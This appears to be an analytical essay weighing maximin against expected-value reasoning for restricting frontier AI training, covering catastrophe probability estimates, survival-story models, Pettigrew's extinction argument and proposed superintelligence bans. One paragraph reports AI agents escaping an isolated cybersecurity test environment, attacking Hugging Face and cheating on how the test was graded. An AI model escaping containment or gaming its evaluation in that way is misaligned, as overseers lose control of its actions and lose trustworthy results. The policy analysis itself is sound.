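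The argument was flawed because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They calculated that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so by their account the flaw had done no harm, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

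Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found that physicists had also misinterpreted their own figures. They wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But their bound allowed an annual risk as high as two in a billion, and at that rate the collider would have a better than even chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Kent also stresses that such figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The survival of the stars puts a limit on the risk but doesn't show how far below that limit the risk is.

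A later safety study, for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, used several arguments as backups for one another. The first was that any black hole the machine made would quickly decay. If that was wrong, a second argument cast doubt on whether a stable black hole could lose its electric charge, which it would have to do to be dangerous. If that failed too, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars showed that such black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. Ord and colleagues consider this combination much stronger than any one of the arguments alone. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that when Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, his figure was far smaller than any plausible chance of error.

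In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that burning nitrogen would lose energy faster than it produced energy, so the fire could not spread. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told an interviewer years later that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent can find no such figure in the Los Alamos analysis, or anything there that could be used to derive one. When he asked the physicist Hans Bethe about it through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

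Physicists assessing colliders and bombs could use well-tested theories, and in the case of colliders, similar collisions had already occurred many times in nature. AI developers have neither advantage. In the running example, a developer who wants to show that the probability of catastrophe is below the break-even figure of 0.001 must at least show that P(X | not A) · P(not A) is below that figure. If the developer's safety argument has a 5 percent chance of being unsound, and catastrophe would then have a 5 percent chance, the product is 0.0025, so the total probability exceeds the break-even figure however low P(X | A) is.

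### Surveys and personal estimates

There is no established way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so people have to rely on judgment. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published in leading conferences and journals, and about a tenth replied. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* covers a 2022 tournament that compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes a new project in which AI systems make the forecasts.

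Prominent researchers have also given probability estimates. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave his on the BBC. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, explained his estimate in comments reported in Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*.

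| Who | Date | Event | Period | Method | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Survey with 1,489 answers | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Forecasting tournament | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Forecasting tournament | Median 0.38% |
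| AI forecasting systems | October 2026 | AI kills roughly a billion people | By 2030; by 2050 | Automated forecasts | Below 0.5%; below 5% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Personal judgment | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Irving | Autumn 2026 | Superintelligence kills everyone | Mainly because of actions in the next few to ten years | Midpoint of his own range | About 50% |

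These figures don't all measure the same thing. People could lose control of their future without dying out, so the researchers' 10 percent covers more outcomes than Hinton's. Other studies define catastrophe far more broadly. In an MIT study published in June 2026, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

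Answers also vary widely around the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. Opinions can shift quickly. The median was only 5 percent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The newer answers are now two years old, and some researchers have become more worried since. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", though without a number.

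Track records don't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate on those questions, it might not be better at forecasting extinction. The project Harford describes tries to reduce this problem by also forecasting smaller AI disasters, such as ones that kill a thousand people, because people can check those forecasts while there is still time to learn from them.

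### Are these numbers more than guesses?

Irving's method shows that a precise-looking figure can contain little information. He used to say that the probability was between 10 and 90 percent and that he couldn't narrow it further. He later decided that the honest thing was to take the middle, 50 percent. The geometric mean, another reasonable average, would have given him 30 percent. Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers studied the arguments for some time before writing *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He takes the danger seriously but says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

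The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would want to see the evidence, and that people should demand the same for AI. They support forecasting in general but argue that nobody has a validated method for forecasting extinction by AI, and that a state needs to justify burdensome restrictions with reasons it can explain to the public.

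Doubting the numbers doesn't make the probability low. The philosopher Carissa Véliz suspects that the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is closer to the truth, but she also says that predictions vary so much because "we are clueless" (The Irish Times, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026). The second remark undermines the first, because if the forecasts contain little information, the low ones are no more reliable than the high ones.

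A government also has to act on some estimate, since allowing AI training is a choice too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this situation with that of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large statistical trials either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The need to decide is a good reason to use rough judgments, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

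### Building an estimate from survival stories

Breaking the question into parts can improve on a single guess. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive AI. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research needed to make AI that powerful. If alignment succeeds, AI becomes extremely powerful but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. If oversight succeeds, people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

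Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If s₁ is the chance that the first succeeds, s₂ the chance that the second succeeds when the first has failed, and so on, the probability of destruction is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne calculate it for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of destruction |
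|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong optimist** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| **Moderate optimist** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| **Alignment fan** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| **Pessimist** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 |

"Destruction" here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, and the period is a few thousand years, much longer than in most surveys. Because the method multiplies the probabilities assigned to each story, moderate disagreements about each one become enormous in the result. The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's.

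The method does show how confident someone must be to call the danger tiny. To get below 0.001 with equal confidence in all four stories, they must give each at least an 82 percent chance of success. Cappelen and his co-authors think the obstacles are too serious for such confidence. For example, competition makes a worldwide ban hard to achieve, and oversight has to keep working for thousands of years while small risks accumulate.

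But the government in the running example needs the probability of catastrophe if it allows training, so it can't use the last column directly as its p. One of the four stories is a ban on AI research, and the government is still deciding whether to restrict training. Without the ban story, the moderate optimist's figure doubles to 0.125. A reader of Hanania's essay points out that surveys have the same problem, since some forecasters may be optimistic only because they expect governments to step in.

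The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of survival stories is incomplete. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, and the ones that share human values might restrain the others. Each additional way to survive lowers the probability of destruction, so Dung argues that the method gives only an upper bound. He suggests combining it with models that estimate the danger directly, which might give a lower bound.

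In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that this is true in principle and are happy to add a fifth story, but they doubt that it makes much difference. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising.

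The comparison isn't very convincing, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have never seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI. The arithmetic is a better defence, because a fifth story with an even chance of success only halves the moderate optimist's figure, to about 0.03. Bringing it down to 0.001 would require a success rate of over 98 percent. Dung's upper bound also depends on the other four numbers being right. If people are too hopeful about alignment, the true probability could be higher than calculated.

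### Probabilities that nobody has argued for

Some advocates of preventing extinction defend their position without such a breakdown. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, so a critic must show that the high-stakes view is vanishingly unlikely. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that this gives a bold claim a respectable probability without offering new evidence for it. He has in mind claims about the far future, such as the "time of perils" hypothesis, and the claim that AI poses a significant near-term extinction risk.

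Thorstad points out that anyone can invent high-stakes stories. In one of his, everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless stories like this contradict one another, so nearly all of them must have minute probabilities. Even if each claim in an argument is assumed to have a 1 percent chance of being true, an argument that needs three independent claims has only a one in a million chance of getting all three.

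Chappell answers in the comments that his 1 percent only illustrated how expected value works. He objected that Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" as if that were enough to dismiss it. Chappell is right about this, since an unlikely hypothesis can supply almost all of an option's expected value. He also denies that Thorstad's starting probabilities are the default that others must argue against, and he thinks that refusing to give any number in effect treats the probability as zero. Another commenter, David Mathers, adds that the carol story is absurdly specific and describes something nobody wants, whereas people have a lasting reason to make the world safer.

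Thorstad is still right that being unable to rule something out doesn't make it 1 percent likely, but people who worry about AI also offer evidence. In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, investigators found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was graded and cheat on it. This is a long way from killing everyone, but it shows that AI systems can act together against their developers' intentions, which is one step in many accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, and nobody has comparable evidence for the carols. Thorstad's criticism is more damaging to arguments that also assume a vast, safe future, because they need several bold claims to be true at once.

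### Can either rule use these estimates?

Most of these estimates put the probability of catastrophe below 50 percent, but they give little support to the idea that it is tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is nearly four times the break-even probability in the running example, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* is right that Pascal's mugging is a poor comparison for probabilities of this size. The best reason to reject a tiny figure is that safety arguments can be wrong, and nobody has one reliable enough to support such a figure.

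The probability for a single decision can be much smaller, though. If AI as a whole has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the danger comes equally from 100 training runs, each run has about a 0.001 probability of causing catastrophe, which is at the break-even point. A government deciding about one run therefore can't use a survey estimate for all future AI as its p.

The stakes determine whether the estimates are precise enough for an expected value calculation. For a decision about frontier training as a whole, with a break-even probability of 0.1 percent, a government would get the same answer from any estimate between 0.38 percent and 50 percent. But if the gain from success were 100 instead of 1, the break-even probability would be about 9 percent. The researchers' median would be barely above that, so the government would need much better estimates than anyone has.

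Rawls's first condition for using maximin is that reliable probabilities are lacking, and the estimates for AI catastrophe are uncertain enough to meet it. People still know something about the probability, because they can give reasons against both one in a billion and near certainty. In another respect, the situation is worse than Knightian uncertainty. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can even list all the harmful events that frontier AI might cause. It proposes that teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Expected value needs this work to improve its probabilities, and maximin needs it to complete its list of outcomes.

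## When do the two rules give opposite verdicts?

Maximin and expected value disagree whenever the option with the better worst outcome has the lower expected value. Either rule can be the one that favours restricting. The cases below vary the running example, in which training yields +1 or −999 and restricting yields 0.

### A small chance of a limited loss

At a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, training has an expected value of +0.9, so the expected value rule favours it, while maximin still favours restricting. The rules disagree because the probability is below the break-even figure of 0.001, and the size of the probability affects only the expected value verdict.

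A larger gain from success widens the range of probabilities at which the two rules disagree, and a larger loss from catastrophe narrows it. When the probability of catastrophe is one in 10,000, expected value favours restriction, as maximin does, once the loss exceeds 9,999 times the gain.

### A worse disaster under restriction

Now suppose the probability of catastrophe from training is 5 percent, but there is a one-in-a-million chance of a plague that only the new model could stop. The plague would be worse than the catastrophe, with a value of −1500.

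| | The model would turn out well | The model would cause a catastrophe | Only the model could stop a plague | Worst outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.949999 | 0.05 | 0.000001 | | |
| **Train** | +1 | −999 | +1 | −999 | −49 |
| **Restrict** | 0 | 0 | −1500 | −1500 | −0.0015 |

Expected value favours restricting by a wide margin. Maximin favours training, because the worst outcome in the table falls under restricting. A government that followed maximin would accept a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of something 50% worse.

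The plague would need a probability of about 3.3 percent, over 30,000 times higher, before expected value favoured training. Maximin would favour training even if the plague's value were −999.01, only slightly worse than the catastrophe. People who argue under maximin can therefore win by describing a slightly worse disaster than their opponents did, provided everyone accepts it as possible. Rawls would not have used maximin here, since neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum.

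### A safeguard that can still fail

Suppose the government can't stop a training run but can require a safety measure. The measure costs 1 unit whatever happens and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.001. The analysis needs separate states of the world for the catastrophes the measure would prevent and those it wouldn't.

| | No catastrophe either way | Catastrophe only without the measure | Catastrophe either way | Worst outcome | Expected value |
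|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 | | |
| **Train without the measure** | +1 | −999 | −999 | −999 | −99 |
| **Train with the measure** | 0 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 | −1 |

Expected value favours the measure, which turns −99 into −1. Maximin rejects it, because in the rare case where the measure fails, the government has suffered the catastrophe and paid for the measure as well. (If restricting were available at 0, both rules would prefer it to either kind of training.)

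The rules disagree because the measure makes the worst case rarer without making it impossible or less severe. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it rejects the measure even at a cost of 0.01. But it would support almost any expense to make the catastrophe milder. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is only one in 10,000, and another measure costs 400 units but limits the catastrophe to −500 in total. Maximin favours this measure because −500 is better than −999, although the expected value of training falls from +0.9 to about −399.

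This disagreement may be the most awkward one for anyone who likes maximin because it seems cautious. Fire alarms, seat belts and backup systems cost money and sometimes fail, and if maximin rejects them for that reason, it isn't cautious in any ordinary sense.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) calls Wald's version of the rule Γ-maximin. This version avoids the problem because it compares each option's lowest expected value instead of its worst outcome. Suppose the probability of catastrophe could be anything from 0.05 to 0.2 without the measure and from 0.0005 to 0.002 with it. The lowest expected values are then −199 and −2, so Γ-maximin favours the measure. It reduces to plain maximin only when the chooser is completely ignorant of the probabilities.

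### A vast loss in a distant world

Suppose the only catastrophe training could cause is a loss of a trillion, with a probability of one in a billion, and that it would happen only if many separate, robust safeguards failed. The expected value of training is about 1 − 1000, or −999, so expected value favours restricting, as does unrestricted maximin. But a modal maximin that counts only close worlds excludes this catastrophe, because so much would have to change for it to occur. The worst close outcome of training is then +1, which is better than the 0 from restricting, so this rule favours training.

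The cutoff on closeness, not the probability, causes this split. If the same catastrophe depended on six numbers coming up in a lottery, it would count as close even if its probability were still one in a billion. Modal maximin would then favour restricting, and the expected value would still be −999.

Neither verdict is very secure. The expected value of training becomes positive if the true probability is below about one in a trillion, and hardly any safety argument is reliable enough to distinguish that from one in a billion. The modal verdict depends on the government knowing that the safeguards are separate and robust, and people sometimes discover only after an accident that they were not.

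### Ties, and how to break them

When two options have equally bad worst outcomes, maximin ranks them equally, however else they differ. Suppose the safety measure in the earlier example were free. It would prevent 99 of every 100 catastrophes and do no harm, but the worst outcome would be −999 with or without it, so maximin would rank the two options equally. Maximin would therefore permit declining the measure, which conflicts with the consensus Manski reports against choosing an option when another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

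The usual remedy is leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin". *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) defines leximin as comparing the options' worst outcomes, then their second-worst outcomes if the worst are equal, and so on. From worst to best, training without the free measure gives −999, −999 and +1, and training with it gives −999, +1 and +1. Leximin favours the measure because its second-worst outcome is better. But if the measure lowers each outcome's value by even 0.01, its worst outcome is lower, and leximin rejects it, just as maximin does. Leximin therefore leaves the earlier disagreements with expected value unchanged.

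Leximin works well when the tie comes from a disaster that nobody can affect. Suppose an asteroid might strike and bring the outcome to −2000 whether or not the government restricts training. Maximin ranks the two options equally because both have a worst outcome of −2000. Leximin then compares the next-worst outcomes, −999 for training and 0 for restricting, and favours restricting. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin proposed "independence of non-discriminating states", the condition that states where two options have the same result should not affect how they compare. Maximin violates this condition in the asteroid case, and leximin satisfies it.

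Leximin works less well when the tie is between two different disasters that happen to be equally bad. If the plague in the earlier table is set at −999, the outcomes from worst to best are −999, +1 and +1 for training, and −999, 0 and 0 for restricting. Leximin favours training because +1 is better than 0. The choice then depends on the smallest stake in the problem, even though a catastrophe from the model is 50,000 times as likely as the plague.

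The result also depends on how the analyst describes the states. If the analyst splits the model's catastrophe into two columns, one for each of two causes, training gives −999, −999, +1 and +1, while restricting gives −999, 0, 0 and 0, so leximin favours restricting. If the analyst splits the plague column instead, leximin favours training. Leximin thus fails Milnor's column duplication condition, which maximin satisfies.

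Another tie-breaker compares the best outcomes when the worst ones are equal. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) proves that no other refinement of maximin can break more ties without violating one of three conditions, one of which is close to column duplication. In the asteroid case, the rule surprisingly favours training, because training's best outcome is +1. The possibility of an unrelated asteroid is therefore enough to make a very cautious rule optimistic.

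*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* describes a version of maximin that breaks ties by how probable the worst outcome is. This version gives the sensible answer in the plague case, but it can't choose between the options in the asteroid case, because the asteroid is equally likely under both. It also needs probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

The table compares these rules when the model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

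| Rule | Equally bad plague and catastrophe | Asteroid under both options |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Tie | Tie |
| Leximin | Train, unless someone splits the catastrophe column | Restrict |
| Worst outcome, then best outcome | Train | Train |
| Worst outcome, then its probability | Restrict | Tie |
| Expected value | Restrict | Restrict |

### Outcomes worse than extinction

So far, we have represented the catastrophe as a single very bad number. If that catastrophe is human extinction, it may not be the worst outcome, because people could also survive in terrible conditions for a very long time. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses this possibility to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and making it a good one.

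He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity. The Fund would lower the probability of extinction in the next century by one in 100,000, and the Foundation would raise it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures would rise or fall in proportion.

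Pettigrew measures value in years of extremely happy human life. In the best future, ten billion people live such lives for a billion years, or 10¹⁹ units. In the worst future, the same number of people live for just as long, but their suffering is as intense as the happiness in the best future. The table below gives the probability of each future if the donor does nothing, and its last column shows how much weight a moderately risk-averse person gives each one.

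| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 0.99 | About 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | About 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

Expected value favours the Happy Future Fund. A happy future is a hundred times as likely as a miserable one, so the donation adds about a billion units on balance. By comparison, saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life.

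The weights come from risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, writes the formula in a way that makes its relation to maximin easy to see. If x₁ is an option's worst outcome, x₂ the next worst, and so on, the option's value is

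u(x₁) + r(P₂) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃) · [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

where P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, P₃ the probability of getting x₃ or better, and r a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, scaled down by r. If r(P) = P, the result is ordinary expected value. Pettigrew uses r(P) = Pᵏ with k of about 1.5. A birdwatcher with that attitude would rather be sure of seeing 36 new species than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

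For such a person, the long happy future counts about 1/300 as much as its probability suggests, while the miserable one counts 1.5 times as much as its probability suggests. The possible misery therefore outweighs the possible happiness by almost five to one. Giving to the Happy Future Fund makes both futures more likely, so it lowers the risk-weighted value by about nine million units, while giving to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount. With Pettigrew's numbers, the verdict reverses once k exceeds roughly 1.4.

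The second part of the argument extends this conclusion to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. They all agree on the odds and on how good or bad each result would be, but three are too risk-averse to want to continue. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because people whose choices might harm others should use a combination of the others' attitudes to risk, with extra weight for the cautious. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor might have to choose the Quiet End Foundation.

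Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and he hopes the paper won't change where anyone donates. He finds that the result holds at any initial probability of extinction, but it fails at k = 1.5 if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It becomes much more fragile if the charities can also make good futures more likely given that humanity survives.

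### How maximin behaves at the limit

As k increases, Pᵏ approaches zero for every probability P below 1. The terms for improvements over the worst outcome therefore shrink to zero, leaving only u(x₁), the utility of the worst outcome. This makes maximin the limiting case of this kind of risk aversion, and one might expect it to favour the Quiet End Foundation even more strongly.

The miserable future remains possible under all three of the donor's options, so each has a worst outcome of −10¹⁹ and maximin ranks them equally. Leximin applied to the list of possible outcomes also ties, because the same four futures are possible under every option. With these numbers, every finite k above about 1.4 favours the foundation, but the advantage shrinks to zero as k goes to infinity. Only the version of maximin that breaks ties by probability favours the foundation, because the foundation makes the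 miserable future slightly less likely.

Maximin's indifference disappears if someone can make extinction certain. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* simplifies the argument to three outcomes: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy lives, or a trillion miserable ones. If survival could lead to either of the last two, maximin favours certain extinction, even if the happy outcome is a billion times as likely as the miserable one. Anyone who uses maximin to argue for preventing extinction therefore has to explain why they exclude outcomes worse than extinction.

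### Replies to Pettigrew

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) object to both parts of the argument. They deny that the climbing example supports giving extra weight to cautious people's attitudes. A more natural explanation of why the leader should turn back is that people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their consent. That principle would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

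They add that deferring to future people's attitudes can be impossible, because present choices affect who will exist. Someone could have a child now, who would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or they could wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Either choice would be wrong by the standards of the resulting child, since the cautious child's standards favour waiting and the risk-loving child's favour the gamble.

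Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most damaging reply accepts the risk aversion in Pettigrew's argument. People could make a miserable future less likely without making extinction likelier, by working against causes of misery such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from misery to happy or middling futures than to extinction. Pettigrew's model has no charity that does this. In his numbers, the Quiet End Foundation reduces the chance of the miserable future by only about one part in 100,000. If a charity could reduce it by 1 percent and make a middling future likelier instead, it would add about 15 billion risk-weighted units, compared with the foundation's nine million. It would also add about ten billion units of ordinary expected value, more than the Happy Future Fund does. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also think that realistic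 ways of hastening extinction would involve violence and would probably make a miserable future more likely.

They use another example to show that aversion to risk differs from aversion to suffering. Two planets have a 0.7 probability of both becoming utopias, worth +100 each, and a 0.3 probability of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. A risk-averse humanity has decided that this gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. It can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. With r(P) = P², ending now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, so the theory favours ending now. Waiting halves the chance that the other planet becomes a dystopia, but it also halves the chance of a utopia, and the theory gives the lost chance of utopia more weight. Maximin ranks the two options equally, because the other planet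 could become a dystopia either way.

Mogensen objects to the second part of Pettigrew's argument. If the point is to respect people's attitudes to risk, he says, a decision-maker should work out how good each option is for each person, given that person's attitude, and then combine the results. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare first and applies a shared attitude to the total. The two methods can conflict. In an example from Pettigrew's answer to an earlier draft, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a safe option gives Asa and Bea 2 units each, while a gamble gives one of them 5 and the other nothing. Both are cautious enough to prefer the safe option for themselves. But the gamble always produces a total of 5 instead of 4, so any sensible rule applied to totals favours the gamble.

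Pettigrew replies that a utilitarian needs to justify to Asa and Bea only the attitude to risk used in the decision, not the decision itself. Utilitarianism specifies which outcomes are best but not how to pursue them under uncertainty, and other moral ideas can fill that gap. Mogensen answers that any ideal of respect strong enough to fill it would also object to overriding what both people want. His own method also has a serious limitation, because it can't assess a gamble for someone who would exist under only some of its outcomes. He concludes that respect for others' attitudes to risk may have little bearing on the distant future.

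If he is right, the argument no longer reaches risk-neutral donors, although it still applies to people who are risk-averse themselves.

One can also give misery special importance without favouring extinction. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, Knutsson (2025) points out that the people who would suffer in a terrible future are probably not the ones who would have flourished in a good one. Gambling on the future therefore exposes some people to extreme harm, without their consent, for the benefit of others. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. This condition excludes some ways of preventing extinction but doesn't require ranking extinction above survival.

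### When the rules agree

Both rules favour an option whose worst outcome is better than the other option's best. They also agree when the choice is between a safe option and a gamble whose probability of disaster is above the break-even figure.

The two rules also agree when a possible loss is large enough and only one option can lead to it. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* covers the extreme case, in which some utilities are infinitely larger than others. The version of maximin that breaks ties by probability is then a form of expected utility maximisation, so someone who regards catastrophe as infinitely bad can follow both rules.

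The table gives the verdicts in each case and a change that would make the rules agree.

| Case | Source of the split | Expected value | Maximin | The rules would agree if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-10,000 chance of −999 | Low probability | Train | Restrict | The probability were above 0.001, or the loss above 9,999 |
| Restricting could end at −1500 | The worst outcome belongs to the safer option | Restrict | Train | The plague were milder than −999, or likelier than about 3.3 percent |
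| Safety measure that costs 1 | The measure makes the worst case rarer but not milder | Adopt | Reject | The measure ruled the catastrophe out |
| Remote loss of a trillion | The cutoff on closeness | Restrict | Train, if only close worlds count | The cutoff included the catastrophe, or its probability were below about one in a trillion |
| Plague and catastrophe both at −999 | Equal worst outcomes | Restrict | Tie | The catastrophe were slightly worse than the plague |
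| Pettigrew's charities | Misery is possible under every option | Happy Future Fund | Tie | The fund could rule out the miserable future |

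## Does maximin justify restricting frontier AI training?

As an argument for restriction, maximin needs three premises:

1. Training a frontier AI model could end in human extinction.
2. Restricting that training could not end as badly.
3. People should avoid the option with the worse worst case.

If all three claims are true, governments should restrict the training. In the running example, the worst outcome is −999 for training and 0 for restricting, so maximin favors restricting. The claim about extinction is easy to grant because it requires only that extinction be possible, which even someone who puts the probability at one in a billion has to accept. Few people would always avoid the option with the worse worst case, but a defender can apply that rule only to choices that meet Rawls's conditions. The claim that restricting could not end as badly is the easiest to challenge, because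 one equally bad possible outcome of restricting would refute it.

### What the advocates claim

Few public advocates of restriction argue from the mere possibility of catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) comes closest, arguing that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. According to the paper, experts generally agree that the risk is above zero, but most of those who warn about it do not call it likely.

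Druzin and colleagues start from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm where serious or irreversible damage threatens. They argue that this precautionary principle now also covers public health and dangerous technologies. They acknowledge some contrary authority, including a World Trade Organization panel which noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. They also invoke the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats. These threats need not be immediate, since the UN Human Rights Committee has considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead under this right.

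At one point in their article, Druzin and colleagues use reasoning close to maximin, arguing that no aim of AI development, however legitimate, could justify it if it unintentionally led humanity to lose control and die out. They compare the aim with the worst outcome without considering how probable that outcome is. By the same reasoning, no state could have approved the particle colliders, since physicists could not reduce the chance of destroying the Earth to zero.

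The legal duty is milder. An international tribunal has tied it to "plausible indications of potential risks", a condition that works much like Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic. The duty also lets states choose how to meet it. Druzin and colleagues do not specify any measures, and licensing or supervision might be enough. They do suggest requiring developers to show that their products are safe before selling them, which would amount to a prohibition for as long as nobody could do so. But they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

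Two bills introduced in September 2026 go much further. Both would prohibit artificial superintelligence, roughly meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and could overpower human institutions. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It has little chance of passing, because bills proposed by individual members rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*) and the government will not support it (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

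ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop superintelligence, punishable by up to life imprisonment. The draft gives no probability of catastrophe. It defines a superintelligent system as one able to seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A developer charged with intentionally building such a system could not use intended benefits "of any kind" as a defence, just as maximin gives no weight to good outcomes.

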